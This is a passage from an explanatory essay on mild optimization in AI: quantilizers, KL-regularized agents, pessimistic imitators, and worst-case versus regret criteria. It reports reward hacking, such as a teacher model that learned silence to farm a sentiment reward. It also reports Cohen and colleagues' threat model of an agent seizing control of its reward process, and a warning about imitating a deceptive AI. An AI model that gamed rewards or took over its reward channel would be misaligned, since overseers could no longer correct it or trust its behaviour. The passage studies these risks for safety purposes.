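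If the proxy ranking were unrelated to these distant effects, the top tenth would contain about as many gains as losses, and they would still mostly cancel. The danger arises when an agent can predict the effects but its proxy counts only some of them. For example, if the proxy is a company's share price, the highest-scoring phone calls might be those that happen to lead to a fire in a rival's warehouse. People make such calls as often as they make calls that happen to prevent fires. Because the calls are ordinary, γ does not protect against them.

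The problem gets worse as agents become better at prediction, because an agent can select for such long chains of events only if it can trace them. Taylor left open how serious the problem would be in practice.

### Good actions and harmful ones

Stuart Armstrong, another AI alignment researcher, described how quantilizing can fail even without butterfly effects. In the favourable case, most actions are mediocre and do little harm, a smaller number are good and also do little harm, and a tiny number score highest but are very harmful. The quantile has to be small enough to exclude most of the mediocre actions and large enough to make the very harmful ones unlikely to be chosen.

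Suppose 99% of γ's probability is on actions with a proxy utility of 1, and 1% is on actions with a proxy utility of 10. Suppose also that one choice in a million has a proxy utility of 20 and a hidden cost of 10,000.

| Strategy | Chance of the harmful action | Average true utility |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copy γ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 1 in 500,000 | 1.2 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 1 in 10,000 | 9.0 |
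| 0.0001-quantilizer | 1 in 100 | −90 |

If only harmful actions score well, no quantile helps, and Armstrong's diagnosis is that the designers have chosen a terrible proxy.

He also considered an agent that keeps every action scoring within some percentage of the maximum, however rare such actions are. This rule excludes mediocre actions but makes it easier to end up with only harmful ones. In the example, an agent that accepts scores within 50% of the maximum keeps the good actions, but one that requires scores within 10% keeps only the harmful action.

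Designers can learn how proxy scores are distributed but can't calculate the hidden costs the same way. Armstrong therefore suggested arranging the task so that a safe, high-scoring plan is sure to exist. For example, designers could ask for a single paperclip, cap the utility at one, and give the agent simple tools for melting and stretching steel. If one safe plan exists, many similar ones probably do too, and together they may outweigh the harmful plans. This relies on people being able to judge that the plan is possible and safe.

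### A model of people as the base distribution

Designers can't write down how people behave, so they would probably train a model to predict it. The model's predictions need some spread. A very accurate model of one person in one exact situation might put nearly all its probability on a single action, which would leave a quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Designers could restore some variety by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of a list of options or the temperature of the room, and pooling the model's predictions. But these details do matter in some decisions. For example, the temperature should affect whether someone wears a jacket.

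*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, considers a language model trained on human text and asked to continue as a good person who wants to accomplish some task. It warns that a small q changes the kind of author the text imitates. A few samples may read like the work of a competent biologist, but the best of a great many may imitate a biologist more capable than any alive, or a deceptive AI posing as one. The essay also questions whether quantilizing is worth the computation, since about 1/q samples provide only ln(1/q) nats of selection. A commenter replied that quantilizing is meant to be safer than agents that don't start from such a model, and that flaws in the training data are a bigger problem than the selection.

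Prompting already involves some selection. In a short online note, Carey points out that a prompted language model resembles a quantilizer with a very low q, equal to the probability that a person would write the prompt. If one text in a billion contains the prompt, conditioning on it can make a harmful continuation up to a billion times more likely than in ordinary text. The guarantee relative to human writing in general then gives almost no protection, so designers have to examine the model's behaviour under the prompts they will use.

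### The gap between a person and an imitator

Even a good imitator can be an unsafe base distribution. Let τ be the trusted person's behaviour, γ the imitator's and p the agent's. Training the imitator makes KL(τ‖γ) small, and the penalty on the agent keeps KL(p‖γ) small, but KL(p‖τ) can still be infinite, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose the person never takes some harmful action, while the imitator takes it with probability 0.5% and otherwise matches the person. KL(τ‖γ) is then only 0.005. If the agent copies the imitator exactly, KL(p‖γ) is zero but KL(p‖τ) is infinite.

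A quantilizer has the same problem. If the imitator were never more than 3 times as likely as the person to take any action, a 0.1-quantilizer built on it would never be more than 30 times as likely as the person to take that action. But ordinary training doesn't limit the ratio between the imitator's probabilities and the person's, and in this example that ratio is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues argue that careful reasoning makes such gaps unavoidable in new situations. A Bayesian imitator considers many models of the person and averages their predictions, giving more weight to models that predicted past actions well. In familiar situations, the models with most of the weight agree. In a new situation they may disagree, and the past data aren't enough to determine which is right. The imitator therefore has to give some probability to actions the person would never take.

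To measure how much, they analysed Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian method that considers every computable model and halves a model's prior weight for each extra bit in its program. Any model of the person can be modified by adding an instruction to start pursuing the proxy utility almost optimally if a certain event E ever happens. If the instruction takes Δ more bits, the new model has at least 2^−Δ times the prior weight of the original. As long as E has never happened, the two models make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight.

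When E happens, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least about 2^−Δ to near-optimal pursuit of the proxy. An agent can follow that policy from then on at a total KL divergence of about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, however long it keeps acting. If the instruction takes 1,000 bits, the divergence is about 693 nats, which averages less than 0.001 nats per action over a million actions.

The length Δ depends on how much code it takes to describe the utility function, the event and the level of performance, plus a constant for a planning program. A sum of rewards takes very little code. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events to happen for the first time, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering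 new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem is consistent with the guarantees for KL-regularized agents, which still hold relative to the imitator. But designers who estimate hidden costs from a person's record, or from the imitator's behaviour in familiar situations, may badly underestimate the costs under γ after an unprecedented event. The result is dangerous if near-maximal proxy utility is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for a capable agent, which might permanently secure the highest possible reward by taking control of the process that assigns it.

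They don't attribute the problem to the choice of KL divergence. Total variation distance measures how much probability the agent moves from some actions to others. Under a limit on this distance, the agent increases the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy, even if γ is a perfect copy of the person. With a limit of 5%, for example, it can move 5% of its probability to the highest-scoring action whether γ takes that action once in a hundred times or once in a billion.

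### The silent teacher

Real language models are not ideal Bayesian reasoners, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether one has a similar weakness. They used Mixtral, an openly available language model, to write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They then used reinforcement learning to change how the teacher's lines were written, with the original Mixtral as the base distribution. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and this score was the reward.

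A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune because the agent either learned nothing or found a high-scoring strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty. The researchers instead capped the KL divergence at 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

With 20 nats of divergence allowed, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Silence takes few tokens, so the teacher could collect many such rewards. Most of the divergence came in the first few exchanges. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same strategy with moderate success.

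GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time. When conversations were longer but the total limit stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter conversations under the 10-nat limit, and more frequent under the 20-nat limit. A developer who looked only at the average divergence per token would have expected milder behaviour in the longer conversations.

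Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data (about e¹⁰) has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They infer that the 10-nat agent was probably further from the human data than from Mixtral. This is a guess, because nobody can calculate the divergence from the people who wrote the data. It may also be true that a transcript with several blank lines in a row will probably continue with more of them, as Mixtral predicts. In that case, staying silent would add little KL divergence because Mixtral's predictions were accurate, and only the initial switch to silence would be evidence that Mixtral differs from people.

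The experiment supports part of the theory. The agent exploited a simple, unusual pattern that incurred little KL penalty to adopt or continue. But that pattern, silence, is simple in itself, whereas the policy in the theorem is simple because a short program can find it by searching for high reward. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test this search step, and that the outcome was bad but not catastrophic.

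### An imitator that asks for help

Their remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. It keeps the models that remain plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

Suppose two models are equally plausible when a car meets an unfamiliar obstacle:

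| | Brake | Swerve | Accelerate | Ask for help |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | – |
| Bayesian imitator | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

If Model 1 is correct, the driver would never accelerate. The pessimistic imitator never does either, but the Bayesian imitator accelerates a fifth of the time.

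As long as the true model of the person is in the plausible set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any agent within a given KL limit of the imitator is therefore within the same limit of the person. The same inequality would restore the quantilizer's guarantee, because a cap of 1/q times the imitator's probability is at least as strict as 1/q times the person's. By admitting less plausible models, designers can make the true model as likely to stay in the set as they want, but the agent will then ask for help more often. Earlier work by Cohen and others proved that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over all time, so requests eventually become rare.

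Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. An ensemble of models might approximate the plausible set, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers every important possibility. The method also needs people available to answer, and it may keep a very capable agent from using good strategies that no person would have considered.

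Other researchers have made the reward pessimistic instead of the base distribution. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to avoid overestimating the quality of answers. Policies did much better with a KL penalty than without one when they used the ordinary reward model, but did better without the penalty when they used the pessimistic one. A developer who trusts such a reward model has less need for a safe γ, but the reward model then has to stay pessimistic about unfamiliar answers, including those that only a more capable agent would find.

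## Whether a worst-case bound justifies mild optimization

The worst-case argument for mild optimization has four premises:

1. The hidden cost is small on average under the base distribution γ.
2. Designers know nothing more about it.
3. People who are this ignorant should guard against the worst case.
4. The mild rule has the best worst case.

If all four are true, designers should use the mild rule. The argument fits the quantilizer best, because Taylor's game assumes this kind of ignorance about a cost that is never negative. For the KL penalty, designers would instead need to know that the costs satisfy the budget E_γ[exp(c/β)] ≤ 1. In both cases, γ has to be safe enough for the bound to be useful. Even if this argument fails, mild rules can be sensible for other reasons, such as limited computing power.

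### An adversary for every rule

Being optimal against some adversary doesn't show that a rule is prudent without further premises, because every concave objective has an adversary, just as every policy maximizes some objective. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research that derives adversaries for penalties on policies, on the states they visit and on state-action pairs. Ortega and Lee do the same for the penalty in modern portfolio theory, where an investor trades average return against risk. If there is no penalty, the adversary can't change any reward, so even a maximizer is optimal against an adversary in this sense.

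Even a terrible rule can be the best strategy against some adversary. In the four-action example, always taking Routine is the best strategy against an adversary who can impose a cost of 6 on each of the other actions. This doesn't justify taking Routine, because nobody has grounds to think that the proxy is right about Routine and badly wrong about every other action.

Designers can use a minimax equivalence to work out which errors they would have to worry about for a rule to make sense. The equivalence justifies the rule only if they have an independent reason to worry about those errors.

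Taylor's ambiguity set does fairly well by this standard. Designers could believe that a proxy's average error under γ is at most k without knowing about quantilizers, and Carey's point about good teachers gives them a reason to believe it. The KL adversary's budget is harder to defend. Tests of reward models provide some evidence that very large errors are rare, but the budget's exact exponential form comes from the penalty. Designers who start from bell-shaped errors of known size don't generally arrive at a moderate β.

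### Costs that designers can rule out

The worst-case argument assumes that designers know less than they usually do. Taylor's adversary can make one steering angle disastrous and leave the angles on either side harmless, but on real roads, nearby angles usually have similar effects. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed guarding only against cost functions that are efficient to compute and that a machine-learning system could learn.

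Christiano's motive was partly practical. Quantilizing by sampling takes about 1/q draws from γ for each action, which is too slow when q is tiny. Designers also can't train a model to win Taylor's game in the usual way, because they can't compute the worst cost over all possible cost functions. If the costs are learnable, they can train two networks together, one that chooses actions and one that searches for the costs that are worst for those actions.

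In one version of this game, the second network bets on whether an action came from the agent or from γ. The two sources are equally likely, and a bet on the agent wins 1 if right and loses 1/q if wrong. The bet is profitable on average exactly when the action's density ratio exceeds 1/q. An agent that leaves no profitable bets is therefore within Taylor's cap, at least as far as the second network can detect.

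Ruling out some costs can allow much stronger optimization. Suppose designers believe that Bizarre and Clever have the same hidden cost. With k = 0.1, that cost is at most 0.1/0.20 = 0.5, so an agent that always takes Bizarre is guaranteed 4.5, compared with 1.65 for the best quantilizer in Taylor's game. But if the designers are wrong and Bizarre alone has a cost of 10, the agent gets −5. An agent trained against learnable costs has the same weakness, because it can incur, without penalty, any cost too complicated for the second network to represent. So does the approach of Liu and colleagues, whose guarantee holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features.

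Designers can also reduce their ignorance by improving the proxy. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) train the proxy through a minimax game. An adversary looks for the policy whose value under the proxy is furthest from its true value, and the next round of training data comes from where that policy exposes errors. Ordinary training minimizes the average error on the available data, so it may miss a rare error that an agent can exploit repeatedly.

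In the experiments, the proxy was a learned simulator of a physical system. Across five control tasks, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2 in regions where the system behaves most abruptly, such as when a foot hits the ground. For a pendulum, the error in these regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. In another test, agents trained entirely inside simulators learned with this method did almost as well as possible in the true environment on all four tasks, while agents trained in conventionally learned simulators failed on three.

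Dann and colleagues suggest the same procedure for reward models. Developers would train a reward model, optimize a policy against it, show people what the policy does, add their corrections to the data and repeat. For this to work, people must recognize the faults that the policy exploits, and developers must be able to run the policy safely while it exploits them, which is easier for a chatbot than for an agent that controls a power grid.

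A defender of the worst-case argument can accept all this and guard only against the errors that remain possible. But the best rule for this smaller ambiguity set may not be a quantilizer, or even mild. In the example where Bizarre and Clever have the same cost, the best rule is to maximize the proxy.

### Choosing with a prior

Even designers who can't rule out any costs might think some more likely than others. A Bayesian would assign a probability to each possible cost function and choose the action with the highest proxy utility minus expected cost, so the spread of the possible costs doesn't affect the choice. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove the corresponding result for language models, where a policy's expected reward depends only on the average reward of each answer.

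An agent that maximizes expected utility never needs to randomize. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, explains that such an agent will toss a coin between two options only if it is indifferent between them. Otherwise, tossing the coin could leave it with the worse option.

For example, suppose designers are sure that a single action carries the whole hidden cost. With k = 0.1, that cost is 10 if the action is Bizarre and 0.53 if it is Clever. If all four actions are equally likely to be the costly one, Bizarre is worth 2.5 on average and Clever 1.87, so a Bayesian always takes Bizarre. If Bizarre has more than about a 31% chance of being the costly one, and the other three are still equally likely, a Bayesian always takes Clever. So a Bayesian can have good reason to avoid the highest-scoring action, but not to use a lottery.

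This sudden switch also supports the worst-case rule, because designers would have to know whether the probability is 30% or 32%, and they have little evidence about actions that people almost never take. The prior is another proxy, and an agent that searches through many actions will tend to find those whose risk the prior understates. A quantilizer needs only an estimate of k, though even that is hard to get.

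The argument against the worst-case rule is that it ignores how likely the worst case is. Suppose designers think there is a 99% chance that the proxy is exactly right and a 1% chance that Bizarre has a hidden cost of 10. Always taking Bizarre then has an expected utility of 4.9, while the 0.2-quantilizer has 2.145. Following the worst-case rule gives up more than half of the expected utility to guard against a 1% risk, and the rule would still select the same quantilizer if the designers put that risk at 90%.

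Ellsberg's compromise of weighing a best estimate along with the worst case avoids some of this. Suppose the best estimate is that the proxy is right. The agent then maximizes

E_p[U] − (weight on the worst case) × k × (largest density ratio).

This is Taylor's game with a smaller k, so the best strategy is still a quantilizer. With k = 0.1, it is the 0.2-quantilizer as long as the worst case gets at least 30% of the weight. Below that, the agent always takes Bizarre. Quantilizing is therefore justified only if the agent is fairly pessimistic, though it need not be completely so.

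A Bayesian might also agree to quantilize in one special case, where the expected costs are the ones the adversary would choose, 3.35 for Bizarre and 0.35 for Clever. Both actions are then worth 1.65, so the Bayesian would accept the 0.2-quantilizer's lottery but would be just as happy to always take Clever.

Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019) show in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty* that when the probabilities are known, some fixed decision is at least as good as any random one under a broad class of criteria that includes expected utility. They also show that for every ambiguity-averse criterion that meets a mild continuity condition, there is a problem in which a random decision is strictly better than every fixed one. Needing to randomize is thus a normal consequence of guarding against ambiguity, so someone who finds it irrational for an agent to prefer a lottery has a reason to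 reject the whole approach.

### The worst outcome or the worst regret

Designers who want to avoid priors still have to choose which quantity to measure in the worst case. Taylor's game uses the agent's true utility. Wang and colleagues argue for using regret, the gap between what the agent gets and what the best policy would have got under the same true reward.

This changes the best strategy in the four-action example, even if the ambiguity set is still every non-negative cost function with a mean of at most 0.1 under γ:

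| Strategy | Guaranteed true utility | Largest possible regret |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copy γ | 0.63 | 4.37 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 1.65 | 3.35 |
| Always Clever | 1.47 | 3.53 |
| Bizarre 33.5%, Clever 66.5% | −0.35 | 2.35 |
| Always Bizarre | −5.00 | 7.00 |

The quantilizer's regret is largest if Bizarre is harmless, because the agent then misses a utility of 5 almost every time. To limit this regret, an agent has to take Bizarre about a third of the time, or 33.5 times as often as under γ. Its guaranteed utility is then negative. Two groups of designers with the same knowledge of the proxy could therefore use very different rules, depending on whether they worry more about harm or missed opportunities.

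A good reason to prefer Taylor's criterion for safety is that designers can often try again after missing an opportunity but may not be able to undo a disaster. A regret criterion makes more sense when the possible harms are limited, such as slightly worse answers from a chatbot.

Wang and colleagues tested both criteria on a small language model, using a separate reward model as a stand-in for true reward. At the best point in training, this reward had improved by 1.43 when minimizing worst-case regret, 1.27 with ordinary GRPO, and 0.79 when maximizing worst-case reward. They also proved that if the proxy ranks answers correctly, minimizing worst-case regret yields at least as much true reward as maximizing worst-case reward for any given size of ambiguity set.

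The result counts only slightly against quantilizers. In Wang and colleagues' theory, the rule that guards against low reward subtracts a multiple of the largest probability the agent gives to any answer. This is Taylor's penalty with a uniform base distribution over all possible answers, most of which are nonsense. A quantilizer that starts from a trained language model would have a much better γ.

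Wang and colleagues also call the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far an agent can pursue a faulty reward but doesn't fix the reward. They prefer to correct the reward itself. The criticism is fair if designers know how to correct the reward, but Wang and colleagues' correction also requires an assumption about how wrong the proxy reward could be.

### Whether the adversary sees the draw

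The quantilizer has the best guarantee only if the adversary chooses the costs without knowing which action the agent has drawn. In Taylor's game, and in Ortega and Lee's game for the KL penalty, the adversary knows the agent's probabilities but doesn't see the draw.

An adversary who could see it would put the whole cost on the chosen action. With k = 0.1, Clever would be worth 2 − 0.53 = 1.47 and Bizarre 5 − 10 = −5. The 0.2-quantilizer's guarantee would be

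0.95 × 1.47 + 0.05 × (−5) = 1.15,

down from 1.65. Always taking Clever would still guarantee 1.47. No lottery can do better than the best single action against this adversary, because the lottery's guarantee is just the average of the guarantees of its actions.

The KL agent's guarantee depends even more on the adversary not seeing which action it draws. At β = 1, the guarantee falls from 1.44 to 0.13 if the adversary sees the action first. The agent's best strategy is then to always take the action that is most likely under p*. In the example, that action is Bizarre, which has a guarantee of 0.39. The KL adversary therefore no longer gives the agent any reason to be mild.

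Economists have debated a similar question since 1961, when Howard Raiffa criticized the preference for Ellsberg's known urn. He argued that choosing the colour by coin toss makes a bet on the unknown urn as good as a bet on the known one, so there is no reason to pay more for the known urn.

Saito (2015), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, replies that Raiffa assumes the toss removes the ambiguity. If we fix the colour of the ball, the toss gives the bettor an even chance of winning. If we instead fix the result of the toss, the bettor is left with a bet on an urn of unknown composition, on black after heads or on red after tails. Saito regards both views as legitimate, and notes that the second makes more sense to someone who thinks the ball's colour is settled after the toss.

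Saito's theory gives each person a number δ between 0 and 1 for how far they believe that randomizing removes the ambiguity. The value of a lottery is δ times its value if randomizing works, plus 1 − δ times its value if it doesn't. For the 0.2-quantilizer this is

δ × 1.65 + (1 − δ) × 1.15,

which is higher than Clever's 1.47 when δ is above about 0.65. Above that level the 0.2-quantilizer is the best strategy of all, and below it the agent should always take Clever.

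For most proxy errors, δ should be close to 1. For example, whether a drug is toxic doesn't depend on which drug a random number generator picks. An adversary who sees the draw would also contradict the premise that the hidden cost is small under γ. If an agent copied γ, each of the four actions would contribute k to its expected cost, for a total of 0.4 instead of 0.1.

Hidden costs can depend on the draw when other people react to what the agent does. For example, a trading program's competitors may see its order and exploit it. Zollman discusses a puzzle in which a person can flee to either of two cities, and an oracle predicts the choice and sends Death there. Tossing a coin gives the person a 50% chance of survival if the oracle can predict only that they will toss it, but it doesn't help if the oracle can also predict what they will do after seeing how it lands.

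An agent also has to act on whatever it draws. Zollman points out that someone who strictly prefers a lottery to one of its options will wish they could draw again if they get that option, and would rather not find out the result. The 0.2-quantilizer is in this position whatever it draws, because Clever alone guarantees 1.47 and Bizarre alone guarantees −5, both less than the lottery's 1.65. If the agent drew again whenever it got Bizarre, it would always take Clever and lose the benefit of randomizing.

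Saito lists this need for commitment as a further problem with Raiffa's argument. Designers can deal with it by writing a program that draws an action and carries it out without reconsidering. The problem is greater for an agent that keeps reviewing its plans by the same worst-case rule.

Recent theories differ on whether ambiguity-averse people benefit from randomizing. In the model of *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025), randomizing before the state is known doesn't help, because mixing two options can change how the person perceives the ambiguity. In *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023), an employer exploits a worker's aversion to ambiguity by leaving the terms of a contract ambiguous, which works only if the worker can't randomize. By the same reasoning, an agent that guards against the worst case but never randomizes could be easier for people to manipulate.

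### Average cost and actual outcomes

A quantilizer's guarantee applies to its average outcome, so a single choice can turn out far worse. Suppose k = 0.1 and Bizarre bears the whole hidden cost. The 0.2-quantilizer's average true utility is then 1.65, but it gets 2 when it draws Clever, which happens 95% of the time, and −5 when it draws Bizarre.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody knows which apple is rotten. But someone who keeps picking from fresh heaps will eventually get a rotten one.

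The bound on expected cost also limits the chance of disaster. If the expected cost is at most k/q and costs are never negative, the ​chance of a cost of C or more is at most k/(qC). With k = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the chance of a cost of 10 or more is at most 5% for one choice. Over 14 independent choices, the chance of at least one such cost could be as high as 51%.

This matters most for harms that people can't undo. MIRI gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. The average cost summarizes the agent's performance well if designers expect thousands of small mistakes, but if one crash would be ruinous, the chance of a crash must stay low over the agent's whole working life. Designers could quantilize over everything the agent does in that time, but then γ has to be safe over the same period.

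Some worst-case methods directly limit the probability of certain kinds of behaviour. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) keeps a set of plausible models of the world and values each policy by the worst of them. If an event has never happened and is simple enough to describe, the set very probably includes a model in which the agent gets no reward once the event occurs. When the set includes such a model, causing the event can't help the agent under its worst-case valuation. This result doesn't depend on how much harm the event would do, so it covers disasters whose severity nobody has estimated. But it applies equally to unprecedented events that would be good, such as the first cure for a disease, and it gives no protection against harms that have happened before. A quantilizer's bound covers those harms too, but allows each to happen up to 1/q times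 as often as under γ.
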